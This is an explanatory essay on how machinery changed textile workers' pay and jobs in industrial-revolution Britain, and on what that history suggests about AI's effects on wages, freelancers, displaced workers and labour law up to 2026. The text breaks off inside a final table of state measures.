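Power looms may still have lowered weavers' pay somewhat, because merchants could threaten to send yarn to a mill. By about 1820, the best power looms were nearly fast enough to compete with weavers earning the low relative pay of the 1760s. But their relative pay had already fallen to about that level, and slumps and the growing number of weavers are enough to explain most of the drop.

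The number of weavers employed in factories rose from 11,000 in 1820 to 45,000 in 1824. The Colne family's income fell from 19 shillings in 1825 to just under 12 in 1826, after a banking crisis cut trade, and it was still 12 in 1833. Pay had partly recovered after earlier slumps, rising by nearly five shillings in 1818, for example. After 1826 the recoveries were smaller, because merchants who wanted more cloth could get it from mills. The power loom did much to keep pay from recovering, though it had not started the fall.

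Estimates of the power loom's advantage over the handweaver vary widely. According to an article in The Wire on Ricardo and AI, one power loom outproduced 10 to 20 handweavers. Allen's figures for loom speeds and working hours imply that a worker minding two of Roberts's looms in the 1820s wove only about three times as much cloth a day as a good handweaver. The power loom's advantage grew later as the looms became faster.

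The wage figures are also rough. Merchants paid by the piece, so earnings varied with each weaver's skill and effort. Much of the evidence comes from inquiries that weavers had petitioned for, where they had reason to stress their poverty, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that observers with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline. The figures may understate the decline, because weavers worked longer as the rates fell. In the golden age they are said to have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. By the 1830s they were working six days of 14 to 16 hours for a small fraction of that. Longer hours helped each household but added more cloth to a market that already had too much.

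According to the 1835 parliamentary report on handloom weavers, a weaver's weekly earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat in 1797–1804, but only 103 pounds in 1818–25.

### Why weavers kept weaving

By 1820 the average factory worker in cotton earned 124 pence a week, a quarter more than a handloom weaver, and the gap kept growing. Yet the number of handloom weavers hardly fell until the 1830s.

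One explanation for the slow decline is pride. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historian David Landes, who attributed it to the "obstinacy and tenacity" of men who would not give up their independence for better-paid work under factory discipline. The historian E. P. Thompson also thought that a weaver who entered a mill lost status, going from a man who ran his own day to a mere "hand".

But weavers also had practical reasons to stay. Weaving was family work. Thompson describes young children winding thread onto bobbins, older ones working a second or third loom, and a wife weaving between household jobs. The Colne family earned just over 23 shillings a week in 1820, when the average weaver earned about eight. A father who went to the mill alone might have gained two shillings for himself, but the family would have lost its best weaver at home. Mill owners mostly wanted women and young people,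 so he might not have got a job.

Weavers also had few other jobs to move to. Between 1806 and 1820 cotton factories added about 36,000 workers, while handloom weaving added 56,000. Spinning was already a factory trade, and the men who had joined weaving for its high pay had no other skill to sell. In *The Handloom Weavers* (2008, first published 1969), Bythell calls the fall in piece rates "spectacular" and finds that weavers left the trade slowly until factory work of all kinds expanded in the cotton districts from the 1820s.

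The timing favours Bythell's explanation over Landes's. If weavers had stayed in the trade mainly out of pride, new factory jobs would have drawn few of them away, but their numbers fell by two-thirds between 1835 and 1845, while factory employment in cotton was growing quickly. However, some of that decline came from old age and death, and by then hunger may have forced out even those who had stayed out of pride.

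Weavers who worked at home suffered most. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that by about 1840 many spinning mills had sheds of handlooms attached, and the weavers in them had little to complain of. Their piece rates had held up better, and they did not lose hours waiting for a foreman to hand out yarn and inspect cloth. Since both groups used handlooms, the contrast suggests that irregular work was part of the home weavers' trouble. But mill owners may have picked the better weavers or given them better cloth to make, in which case the place of work explains less of the difference.

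### Pay in the mills

Factory workers' money wages held steady, but they gained little from the industry's success. Their average wage was 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 in 1820. Prices rose much more, so by Allen's price index their real wage fell by about 10 percent. It then grew little until about 1850, although their machines became much faster.

The average covers very different jobs, from male mule spinners to the children who joined their broken threads. In Allen's costings for an 1818 weaving mill, a power-loom weaver earned 132 pence a week, the watchman 195, each mechanic 172, and the sweeper 87. The weavers were mostly women, which helps explain why the watchman earned nearly 50% more than they did.

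These figures imply that a young woman at a power loom earned a third more than the average handloom weaver did two years later. In some households a daughter must have brought home more than her father. A family could make up part of its lost handloom earnings this way only if it had daughters old enough for the mill, which excluded couples with small children.

Average pay across the cotton industry, in factories and homes, fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 108 in 1820. Almost all of that fall came from handloom weavers, who made up about two-thirds of the workforce. Building labourers' earnings rose steadily, and by the middle of the century they earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers.

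### Ricardo's second thoughts

David Ricardo changed his mind about machinery during the worst of this fall in wages. In May 1817 the economist John Barton wrote to him that machines could reduce the demand for labour, and Ricardo rejected the argument. In 1819 he entered Parliament, joined a committee on poor relief, and said in his first speech that wages were too low to support workers. That August troops broke up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, many of them weavers. By 1821 Ricardo had accepted in print much of what Barton had told him. Acemoglu and Johnson infer from this order of events that what he saw changed his mind, since he already knew the theory.

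Ricardo explained the danger in his new chapter with an example. A master spends £13,000 a year on wages, and his workers produce goods worth £15,000, which leaves him a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to build a machine, so he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of goods. After he takes his usual £2,000 to live on, he has £5,500 for the next year's wages. His income is unchanged, but he can employ fewer than half as many people. Ricardo concluded that the same cause that raised a country's net income, by which he meant profits and rents, could "render the population redundant, and deteriorate the condition of the labourer".

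Ricardo did not come to oppose machinery. He said that he had assumed a sudden change to make the principle clear, that real inventions spread gradually, and that a country which discouraged them would drive its capital abroad. Joel Mokyr, who has doubts about technological job losses, reads Ricardo's chapter as allowing that higher productivity would eventually raise saving and the demand for labour.

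If the weavers changed Ricardo's mind, they were an imperfect example, because most of the fall in pay he could have seen by 1821 came from slumps and too many people entering the trade. He was right that a machine can leave workers worse off while the country gets richer, but the strongest evidence came in the fifteen years after he wrote.

### The wage formula

Acemoglu and Johnson build on Ricardo's point that higher output per worker need not raise wages. The task model that Acemoglu developed with Restrepo gives a simple way to see when it does:

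average wage = labour's share of tasks × output per worker

Suppose people do 65 percent of the tasks in an economy, machines do the rest, and each worker's output is worth $100 an hour. The average wage is then $65. Now suppose a new technology takes over some of the workers' tasks, and labour's share falls to 60 percent.

| Case | Labour's share | Output per worker | Average wage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
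| Before | 0.65 | $100 | $65.00 | |
| Automation, output up 10% | 0.60 | $110 | $66.00 | +1.5% |
| Automation, output up 5% | 0.60 | $105 | $63.00 | −3.1% |
| Automation and new tasks, output up 5% | 0.65 | $105 | $68.25 | +5.0% |

Output has to rise by about 8.3 percent for the average worker to break even. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces is therefore the worst kind for wages, because it takes their tasks without making the economy much richer. Horrocks's loom of 1802 was such a machine, since it barely covered its costs. In the last row, new tasks return labour's share to its starting level, and workers get the whole gain.

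The formula holds exactly only under the strong assumption that each task keeps the same share of total spending however cheap it becomes. If people spend a smaller share on the automated tasks once they are cheap, labour's share of income falls by less than its share of tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson acknowledge that wages should rise with productivity in the long run if firms can double output by doubling all their inputs and can buy as many machines as they like without driving up the price. Their pessimistic case is therefore strongest in the short run, which lasted decades for the weavers.

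The formula also gives an average, so it doesn't show differences between workers. Between 1806 and 1820, factory workers' money wages were flat while handloom weavers' wages fell by more than half. A country could end up in the second row of the table, with slightly higher average wages, while the people who used to do the automated tasks earn far less.

Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers share in the gains only if they have enough bargaining power to claim them. They expect AI to produce results as bad as those of the early nineteenth century, or worse, if companies use it mainly to automate work and monitor employees. Wages could rise if companies instead use it to give people better information and new tasks.

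### Pay in exposed jobs since 2022

Salaried workers in exposed jobs have not seen their pay fall nearly as far as the weavers' did, and the evidence on whether it has fallen at all is mixed. The payroll records discussed earlier show stable base pay for young people hired into exposed jobs, and the Danish study found no measurable effect on earnings. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), which uses American survey data up to August 2025, finds notable gains in weekly earnings in the more exposed occupations. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes research by Johnston and Makridis, who found that employment and total wages rose on average in more exposed sectors but fell where AI replaced people's work more directly.

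Average earnings can rise when firms hire fewer beginners, even if nobody gets a raise. Suppose a team has eight experienced people on $1,600 a week and two juniors on $800, an average of $1,440. If one junior leaves and is not replaced, the average rises 5 percent to about $1,511. Hiring of young people into exposed jobs has fallen, so this effect may explain some of the measured gain. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because workers under 26 are a small part of most occupations.

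*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) compares how pay varies with schooling and experience in the quarter of American occupations most exposed to AI and the quarter least exposed, using earnings data from 2018 to June 2026. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling went with about 7.5 percent higher pay in the most exposed jobs. Since then, that premium has fallen by 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs. For four years of college, the loss comes to a little over 2 percent of pay.

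The value of experience changed too. An extra year now adds 0.26 points more than before for someone three years into a career, about the same as before for someone with fifteen years, and 0.12 points less for someone with twenty-five. Added up over a career, these changes still leave experienced workers better off relative to newcomers, by about 2.8 percent for a worker with 18 years of experience and about 2.4 percent for one with 25.

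Levy Yeyati and his co-authors' explanation is that AI supplies the kind of knowledge taught in schools and books, so employers pay less for it. They argue that judgement learned on the job becomes more useful alongside AI, and that people acquire it fastest in their first years at work. In their account, more of a person's knowledge late in a career is tied to older ways of working, and that knowledge loses value.

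The timing supports them, since both changes appear after ChatGPT's release and a test dated to the start of the pandemic shows no effect. But the researchers cannot observe knowledge directly. They measure experience as years since leaving school, which includes years out of work, and other troubles in the graduate job market could also have reduced the value of a degree in office jobs.

They also estimate that wage losses grow with exposure, which conflicts with the 2025 finding of gains. Their result is somewhat more convincing because their data run ten months longer and they compare people with the same schooling and experience, so a shortage of juniors cannot raise their averages as it does in the example. In either case, wages changed by a few percent, whereas the weavers' wages fell by more than half.

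### Workers paid by the job

Employers rarely cut salaries, and when they need less work they usually hire fewer people. Freelancers lack this protection, because a client can offer less or go elsewhere at the next order. Similarly, cotton mill workers on fixed weekly wages earned about as much in 1820 as in 1806, while merchants could cut a weaver's rate each time he brought back cloth. If AI is reducing what some work is worth, the effect should appear first in freelance markets.

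In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) followed freelancers on a large international platform from May 2022 to October 2023. After ChatGPT appeared, translators' earnings fell by nearly 30 percent and web developers' rose by about 66 percent. Experienced translators were more likely to leave the market than less experienced ones.

Qiao and colleagues explain both results with a model in which AI improves in steps. Each step lowers the freelancer's cost of doing a job, because the program does part of it. Each step also shrinks the market, because some clients no longer need a freelancer. In the textbook version of this kind of model, a freelancer's profit depends on the gap between the size of the market and her cost. With invented numbers:

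| Stage of AI | Market size | Freelancer's cost | Gap | Effect on freelancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | 60 | |
| AI helps with the work | 95 | 25 | 70 | Gain |
| AI does much of the work | 70 | 15 | 55 | Loss |

The gains eventually run out because costs cannot fall below zero, while the market can keep shrinking. Qiao and colleagues call the turning point an inflection point and the period before it a honeymoon. By their account, translators had passed it when ChatGPT arrived, but web developers had not.

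They tested the idea on eleven more kinds of freelance work and on the 2023 release of the stronger GPT-4. Some occupations gained from both releases, some lost from both, and others gained from the first but lost from the second. None lost from the first and then gained from the second. The results fit the idea, but two releases a few months apart are weak evidence for their view that the change cannot be reversed.

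Other studies also show that translators and writers lost income. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that freelancers in exposed writing services got 2 percent fewer jobs a month after ChatGPT and earned 5 percent less. It also covers research in which Google Translate reduced translators' earnings but changed their prices little. Translators lost work, while the weavers kept working at lower rates. Translators on a platform can set a price and wait for a client, whereas most weavers had to accept what the merchant offered.

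The evidence on programming is less consistent. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites research by Demirci and others, who found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs that AI could easily do fell by 21 percent relative to posts for manual work. Yet the web developers Qiao studied were earning more in the same period. The two studies may have covered different platforms, and the number of job posts does not measure what each freelancer earns. Clients may have stopped posting small coding jobs while developers used ChatGPT to take on larger ones.

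The developers' gain also dates from three years ago. AI agents now complete entire software projects that clients would once have hired freelancers to do, so developers may no longer be gaining, at least on simpler web work. Nobody has yet published equally detailed earnings data for 2026.

"Using the Tool That Replaces You" is based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who use AI in their work. There is already too little work for everyone who wants it, and their clients, who are in richer countries, can use the same AI instead of paying a freelancer. A freelancer who refuses to use AI is slower than her rivals, but if they all use it, together they can supply far more work than clients want to buy. The author calls their position the adoption bind, and it resembles that of the weavers who worked longer as rates fell. Thirty interviews cannot show how much anyone's income changed.

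### Pay in the next job

For people who lose a job altogether, the main question is what the next one pays. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers Americans who lost a job they had held for at least three years because their employer closed, moved, cut the position or had too little work. There were 3.3 million in 2023–25, 746,000 more than in the survey for 2021–23. About two-thirds had found work by January 2026, much the same share as in the previous survey.

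Among workers who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as they had in the old one, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey.

The survey does not record whether AI was involved, but there are good reasons to doubt that it caused most of the change. Manufacturing, where generative AI does little of the work, accounted for 215,000 of the 746,000 additional displaced workers. In 2021–23 employers were short of staff and wages and prices were rising unusually fast, so people who lost jobs then could match their old salaries in dollars more easily than usual. Displaced workers also found new jobs at similar rates across broad occupational groups, with 69 percent of sales and office workers and 65 percent of managers and professionals re-employed. If AI were already greatly reducing the number of office jobs available, office workers should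 be finding new jobs less often than others.

The figures do show that AI is arriving at a bad time for people who lose a job. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs research found that the real earnings of workers displaced by earlier technologies grew more slowly for years than those of other people who had lost jobs, and that the displaced workers were more likely to become unemployed again. A worker who loses an AI-exposed job now therefore faces a weaker job market, with skills that may be worth less in it.

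### Whether gain followed by loss could happen again

The weavers gained because a machine removed the bottleneck in the stage before theirs. The same could happen wherever AI makes one stage of work cheap and the next stage still needs people. If AI writes far more code, people have to test it and check its security, and if it drafts more contracts, lawyers have more to review. Wages in those jobs could rise for several years, provided that customers want much more of the finished product.

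Any period of higher earnings from AI would probably be shorter than the one the weavers had. About two decades passed between the cotton mills of the 1780s and the first profitable power loom, and nearly two more before power looms wove a tenth of the cloth. Some of the freelance occupations that Qiao and colleagues studied gained from one version of an AI program and lost from a later version. A program that writes code can also be trained to test it, whereas weaving required a different machine from spinning.

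Pay could also fall before AI can do the second job. Weavers lost about a third of their earnings between 1806 and 1815, mostly because newcomers crowded into an easily learned trade while markets were bad, rather than because of the power loom. Online platforms make entry even easier, since a person in Dhaka or Manila can start checking AI translations the week after hearing that it pays. Jobs that require a licence or years of practice have more protection, so a lawyer's review would keep its value longer than a proofreader's.

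Crowding and automation can both lower pay, and a worker may not be able to tell which is responsible. They call for different remedies, and job counts can help to tell them apart. If a freelance market completes more jobs each month while the rate per job falls, the likely cause is too many workers. If the number of jobs also falls, clients are probably using AI instead. By this test, the handloom weavers had a crowding problem until about 1820, when they were still weaving more cloth every year, and an automation problem afterwards. Translators seem to have reached the automation stage already, since they lost jobs while their prices barely moved.

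## Laws, unions and relief: how institutions shifted the losses

Handloom weavers asked Parliament for help with their pay for more than thirty years, and got several inquiries but no wage law. Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, as Acemoglu and Johnson point out, and from 1799 the law forbade workers to bargain together. However, one group of textile workers kept its trade and its high pay after the arrival of a machine that employers hoped would replace it.

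### What Parliament did

| Date | Measure | Mostly helped | Mostly hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Death penalty for destroying a mill | Mill owners | Rioters |
| 1799–1800 | Combination Acts ban unions | Employers | Workers who could not organise in secret |
| 1808 | Minimum rates for cotton weaving fail in the Commons | Merchants | Handloom weavers |
| 1809 | Repeal of old rules on woollen cloth, including a ban on one machine | Clothiers with machines | Skilled cloth finishers |
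| 1812 | Death penalty for breaking knitting frames | Employers | Luddites |
| 1813–14 | Repeal of wage-setting by magistrates and of compulsory apprenticeship | Employers of untrained workers | Trained men |
| 1824–25 | Unions become legal, with tight limits on strikes | Skilled men who were already organised | People whom their unions kept out |
| 1833 | Factory Act limits children's hours | Young children | Families that needed their wages |
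| 1834 | New Poor Law restricts relief | Local taxpayers | Unemployed people fit for work |
| 1847 | Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in mills | Mill workers | Mill owners |

Until 1824, most of these measures removed workers' protections or punished people who sought them. Later measures gave workers some help, but seldom those whom machines were displacing.

### Breaking machines

Crowds attacked spinning machines in several parts of England in the 1770s. In Lancashire in 1779 they wrecked one of Arkwright's mills and many large jennies, but generally spared jennies of about 20 spindles, which fitted in a cottage. They were angry about who owned the new machines. Cotton spinners told a parliamentary committee that "the Jennyes are in the Hands of the Poor", whereas the patent machines mostly belonged to the rich. The committee rejected their case in 1780. Lancashire's magistrates had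 already declared that a county that destroyed its machines would only lose the trade to another.

Schneider thinks the booklet of that year, which called for a tax on spinning machines, may contain the first proposal for an automation tax. The tax was never adopted.

Acemoglu and Johnson quote an older history in which the riots stopped after 1779 because weaving took in the displaced spinners. But in 1787 a crowd in Leicester destroyed machines for spinning worsted, a smooth woollen yarn, and Leicester had no cotton boom to absorb its spinners.

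The Luddites, who took their name from an imaginary leader called Ned Ludd, broke machines between 1811 and 1816. In Nottinghamshire they mostly broke knitting frames, a technology more than two centuries old. The knitters objected to employers who paid below the customary rate, hired untrained workers or made shoddy stockings. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy shears, attacked shearing frames, which did replace them. Crowds in Lancashire attacked mills with power looms in 1812, when handloom weavers still made nearly all cotton cloth.

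The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the troubled districts, and a special court at York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

Violence raised some workers' pay for a while. Several Nottingham employers improved their rates during the attacks, and a bill to regulate the knitting trade passed the Commons in 1812 before the Lords rejected it. There is less evidence that the violence stopped the machines. After Luddites wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough in 1816, he concentrated production in Devon, so Loughborough lost the jobs. In 1826 rioters in east Lancashire smashed around 1,000 power looms. By Allen's figures, the number of power looms still grew more than sevenfold between 1820 and 1835, so the riot set the industry's growth back by a few weeks.

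The best measurements come from farming. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth studied the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, when farm labourers across 45 counties burned barns and attacked threshing machines. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. Caprettini and Voth located the machines using newspaper advertisements and farming surveys, and found that riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with a machine and 13.6 percent of parishes without one.

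Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would distort that comparison. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil to estimate the effect of machines on riots. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and parishes with heavy clay had fewer of them for reasons unrelated to how likely labourers were to riot. The soil-based estimate is more than six extra riots per machine, about 17 times larger than the simple estimate, which seems too large to take literally. Many machines do not appear in newspaper advertisements, which lowers the simple estimate, but soil may also have affected riots in other ways, such as through how much winter work there was. The evidence that machines increased riots is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many riots each machine caused.

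Riots were rarer near manufacturing towns, where labourers could leave for other work. Machines had a stronger effect on rioting where enclosure had taken the common land that labourers could otherwise have relied on.

An earlier version of the study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that machine adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas where riots had taken place. If so, the rioters delayed job losses for others in their trade. But the abstract of the published article omits this finding, so the evidence for it is weak. The consequences for the rioters are better documented. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted.

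### The weavers' petitions

Most weavers who wanted help petitioned for it. In 1808 George Rose, a minister, introduced a bill to set minimum rates for cotton weaving, then withdrew it when other MPs attacked it. Thousands of weavers gathered in Manchester to protest, and soldiers killed one of them. The weavers then went on strike. Merchants promised higher rates but soon broke the promise.

A minimum rate might not have saved the weavers. With markets closed by the war, merchants who had to pay more per piece would probably have given out less yarn. Magistrates fixed rates for London's silk weavers under the Spitalfields Acts from 1773 to 1824. Those with work earned more than silk weavers elsewhere, but manufacturers moved much of the trade to Essex and Cheshire, where the Acts did not apply. A national rule would have stopped manufacturers from avoiding it by moving within the country,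 but it would also have made power looms worth buying sooner.

Parliament instead repealed the existing rules. A statute of 1563 had let magistrates set wages and required seven years' apprenticeship. It had never fully applied to cotton, which was hardly a trade when the statute was passed, so weavers lost mainly a legal argument with its repeal.

The cloth finishers lost much more. A law of the 1550s banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the fibres on woollen cloth, and finishers had paid lawyers to have the ban enforced. Parliament suspended the old woollen laws in 1803 and later repealed them. Schneider and Vipond note that fear of displacement often led to political barriers against new machines before the era of modern growth. The gig mill ban was one of the last such barriers in English cloth-making. Three years after the repeal, some of the finishers it had protected were breaking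 machines.

In 1834–35 a select committee heard the weavers sympathetically and favoured some regulation of rates, but the Commons voted it down. A royal commission then studied the subject for four years and concluded in 1841 that law could not raise the weavers' wages and that they should keep their children out of the trade. The advice was sound for the children, but it did little for middle-aged weavers already in the trade.

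### The self-acting mule

Mule spinners did far better. In the mid-1820s Manchester employers, tired of strikes, asked the engineer Richard Roberts to build a mule that would work without a skilled man. He patented one in 1825 and an improved version in 1830. It moved its own carriage and wound its own yarn, so the job required almost no strength. Andrew Ure, a writer who admired factories, called it "a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes".

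Minoletti (2011), in *The Importance of Ideology*, gives average earnings in Lancashire cotton mills in 1833, when the new mule was starting to spread:

| Job | Mostly done by | Workers in the returns | Shillings for a 69-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mule spinner | Men | 3,797 | 25.7 |
| Power-loom weaver | Women and girls | 10,171 | 10.8 |
| Throstle spinner | Women and girls | 1,123 | 7.8 |
| Piecer (joined broken threads for mule spinners) | Children | 7,157 | 5.4 |
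| Scavenger (cleaned under the mules) | Children | 1,247 | 2.9 |

Women also spun cotton on the throstle, a descendant of Arkwright's water frame, but they earned less than a third as much as the men on the spinning mules.

In Lancashire, Roberts's machine did not bring mule spinners' pay down towards that of throstle spinners, despite employers' hopes. Men stayed on the new mules as "minders", and late in the century they were still among the best-paid manual workers in cotton.

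Historians differ on why men kept their jobs as mule spinners after the self-acting mule was introduced. William Lazonick gives the most weight to the union and to the way mills managed children. A mule spinner recruited, paid and disciplined his own piecers, so the owner needed fewer supervisors. Mary Freifeld argues that somebody still had to adjust the self-acting mule constantly as the yarn built up, and that men had kept that skill while women had lost the chance to learn it.

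From 1810 the Manchester firm McConnel and Kennedy put women on its mules in place of men to save wages, but the women did not hire or supervise piecers, so the firm needed more overlookers. It gave up in 1820 because of wasted cotton and the cost of finding staff. Michael Huberman, who studied the firm, doubts that bigger machines drove women out. He thinks mills lengthened their mules because they already had men to work them.

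People believed women could not control piecers partly because they expected spinners to do it by hitting them. A 15-year-old piecer told the factory commissioners in 1833 that all eight men he had worked for hit him regularly. The two women he had worked for never did, and got the children to work by giving them halfpennies, food and marbles.

Minoletti thinks that hostility to women in authority explains much of their exclusion, and the evidence on overseers supports his view. Overseeing took no special strength and no union guarded the jobs, yet all 199 overseers the commissioners interviewed in textile mills were men. At a Leeds woollen mill in 1830, a man earned 24 shillings a week for supervising 120 women, none of whom earned much more than ten.

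He also disputes the explanation in *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning*, which attributes the shift to men at Samuel Oldknow's firm to the strength that large mules required. Women there had earned 87 percent as much as men, but none were left by 1793. The firm still had mules of 108 spindles alongside ones of 256, and a woman who could work a mule in 1792 could presumably have worked the smaller ones a year later.

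Glasgow's spinners lost a long strike in 1837, and a court sentenced five of their leaders to transportation. Employers there then brought in the new mules and put women on many of them. Beliefs about women were much the same across Britain, so they cannot explain why Glasgow differed from Lancashire. The contrast is the best evidence that the union mattered, although mills in the two places also spun different yarns and had different management traditions.

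The Lancashire spinners had a union of some kind throughout the 1799–1824 ban on unions, often disguised as a sick club. They could keep it secret because they were only a few thousand men in a few towns. They could also hurt an employer by striking. Going by the 1833 returns, each spinner who walked out stopped the work of two or three children as well as a costly machine.

The spinners' success harmed other workers. The union tried to keep out women, the Irish and any boy who was not related to a spinner. Standard lists of piece rates, the first of which was Bolton's in 1813, made it pointless to hire a woman who did not manage her own piecers, because she cost the same as a man. Piecers also had poor prospects. If a spinner kept his job for 30 years and had two piecers at a time, each staying ten years, six piecers would have worked under him by the time his job fell vacant.

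The union did not protect the number of jobs either. In the 1820s and 1830s owners lengthened mules or coupled them in pairs, so one man could do the work of two.

Hand spinners, scattered over the whole country and easily replaced, had none of these advantages. But organisation explains only part of the contrast. The self-acting mule still needed a minder, so there was a well-paid job to fight over, whereas no hand-spinning jobs were left for a union to defend. Only Parliament could have made the mill owners share their gains with the hand spinners, by a tax like the one proposed in 1780.

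### Whether the Factory Acts gave women's and children's jobs to men

Some of the men who campaigned for shorter hours wanted women out of the factories. In 1841 a delegation from Yorkshire asked the politicians Peel and Gladstone to gradually remove all females from them. The Act of 1844 limited women to twelve hours a day and the Act of 1847 to ten, while no law limited men's hours. An employer who wanted long hours therefore had a reason to prefer men.

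The factory inspectors' returns for cotton show little sign that employers replaced the workers whose hours were restricted with adult men. The share of workers who were children under 13 fell from about 13 percent in 1835 to about 5 percent in 1838, after the 1833 Act had banned those under nine and limited the rest to about 48 hours a week. Older girls and women made up most of the difference. Adult men stayed at roughly a quarter of the workforce, and their share was still not much above that in 1850, after the ten-hour law. Mills could not run without the women and teenagers, so when their legal hours ended, the machines usually stopped for the men as well.

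The fall among children is probably exaggerated. England did not register births until 1837, and parents and owners both had reason to add a year or two to a child's age. This may be why research on factory records, discussed earlier, finds that the early Acts reduced child labour only slowly. The silk industry also won an exemption from the limits for children aged ten to twelve by persuading Parliament that it could not manage without child workers.

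Women were divided over the ten-hour day. Just under 55 percent of those the inspectors surveyed in 1849 were in favour. Minoletti warns that many saw it as a way to shorten everyone's day, so their support is weak evidence that they wanted to give up factory work.

### Who paid for poor relief

Parishes funded poor relief through a local property tax. When spinning disappeared from a Suffolk village, its farmers and householders paid for the relief, while the mills' profits went to owners in Lancashire and Derbyshire. Spending on relief in England and Wales rose from about £2 million a year in the mid-1780s to nearly £8 million in 1818. Population growth and high food prices account for much of the increase, and nobody can isolate the share due to machines.

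Before 1834, many southern parishes topped up low wages according to the price of bread and the number of children in the family. This kept labourers' families fed and let farmers pay less. Single women who had lost their spinning work got the least from these payments.

The questionnaires from the inquiry that led to the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 recorded many parishes without regular work for women, but the commissioners concluded that relief itself made people idle. Under the Act, people fit for work were supposed to get help only in a workhouse, in conditions worse than those of the poorest labourer outside. Spending on relief had fallen to about £4 million by 1837, which benefited local taxpayers. Many northern towns resisted the new system and kept giving money or food to weavers and mill hands during slumps, so it was harshest in the rural south, where the spinners had been.

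The commissioners also paid for several thousand southerners to move to the mill districts, the kind of help spinners had needed fifty years earlier. The scheme ended when trade slumped in 1837.

### Who is protected now

A clerk in 2026 can vote, can legally join a union and can usually claim unemployment insurance if she is dismissed. These rights and protections go far beyond those of 1808, though they cover some people affected by AI much better than others.

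American unemployment insurance requires recent earnings. Graduates who have never been hired have none, so the young people who seem to be losing most from AI get no benefits. Freelancers are normally excluded too, although Congress covered them temporarily during the pandemic. Part-time workers may earn too little to qualify, and some states refuse people who are looking only for part-time work. The National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group, says that most jobless workers are not eligible.

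Employers fund the scheme through a payroll tax, and those that dismiss more people generally pay a higher rate. This puts part of the cost on the firm that cut the jobs, which parish relief never did. But a firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave pays no more than before, which adds to the problem.

Britain's main benefit, Universal Credit, depends on income, not past contributions, so an unemployed 18-year-old school-leaver can claim it. Single people under 25 receive a low amount.

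Unions are legal in the United States, but only about 6 percent of private-sector employees and about a third of public-sector employees belong to one. Many clerks work for state governments and universities, and state law largely determines whether public employees can bargain collectively. Illinois protects that right, while Texas denies it to most public employees. Freelancers who agree on a common price may be breaking competition law, which treats them as separate businesses. Their position is somewhat like that of workers under the Combination Acts.

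Some unions have already bargained over AI and automation. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI or treating its output as a writer's work. In 2025, dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts ratified a contract, running to 2030, that bans fully automated equipment. Both groups are small and can halt an expensive operation, as the mule spinners could. Customer service agents lack this bargaining power if a program can answer their calls during a strike.

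The limits on automation that unions negotiate also tend to protect people who already have the job. A port that cannot automate may keep all its current dockers but hire few new ones.

### Laws and bills on AI and jobs

The measures that have progressed furthest collect information. The WARN Acts require larger American employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and three states now ask these employers whether AI is to blame, according to Giella (2026) in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. New York added the question in 2025, and over the following year no employer cited AI in its notice.

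Yet employers across the country blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier. Companies seem more willing to mention AI to investors than on a government form. Some of the gap may be innocent, since a manager can be unsure whether AI or a weak market caused a cut. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox."

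California's version, signed on 30 September 2026, will also require a quarterly public summary of jobs displaced by technology. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, by the employers' law firm Littler, notes that the thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same. Small cuts and hiring that never happened will therefore still go unreported. New York's legislature has passed a bill that could fill some of this gap by making businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026).

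California has also restricted the use of AI to decide whom to fire. *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* (Dent, 2026) describes rules on software that selects workers for dismissal or monitors them. Under these rules, an employer can still replace a whole department with a program, provided a person makes the decision.

Many recent bills in Congress concern training, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) is the closest to the machine tax of 1780. It would tax AI companies to pay for training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. The Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers support it.

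The most detailed plan for the unemployed is the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which Ron Wyden introduced with three other Democrats. It would require every state to pay benefits for at least 26 weeks, widen the rules for part-time workers, pay people wages while they retrain, and create an allowance for jobseekers. A similar Wyden bill would have created a permanent benefit for the self-employed (Senate Finance Committee, *Wyden, Bennet, Beyer Introduce Bicameral Bill to Overhaul Unemployment Insurance*, 2023), but it did not become law.

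| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York: AI question on layoff notices | In force since 2025 |
| Connecticut: layoff notices must address AI; applicants must learn when AI is used in hiring | In force since October 2026 |
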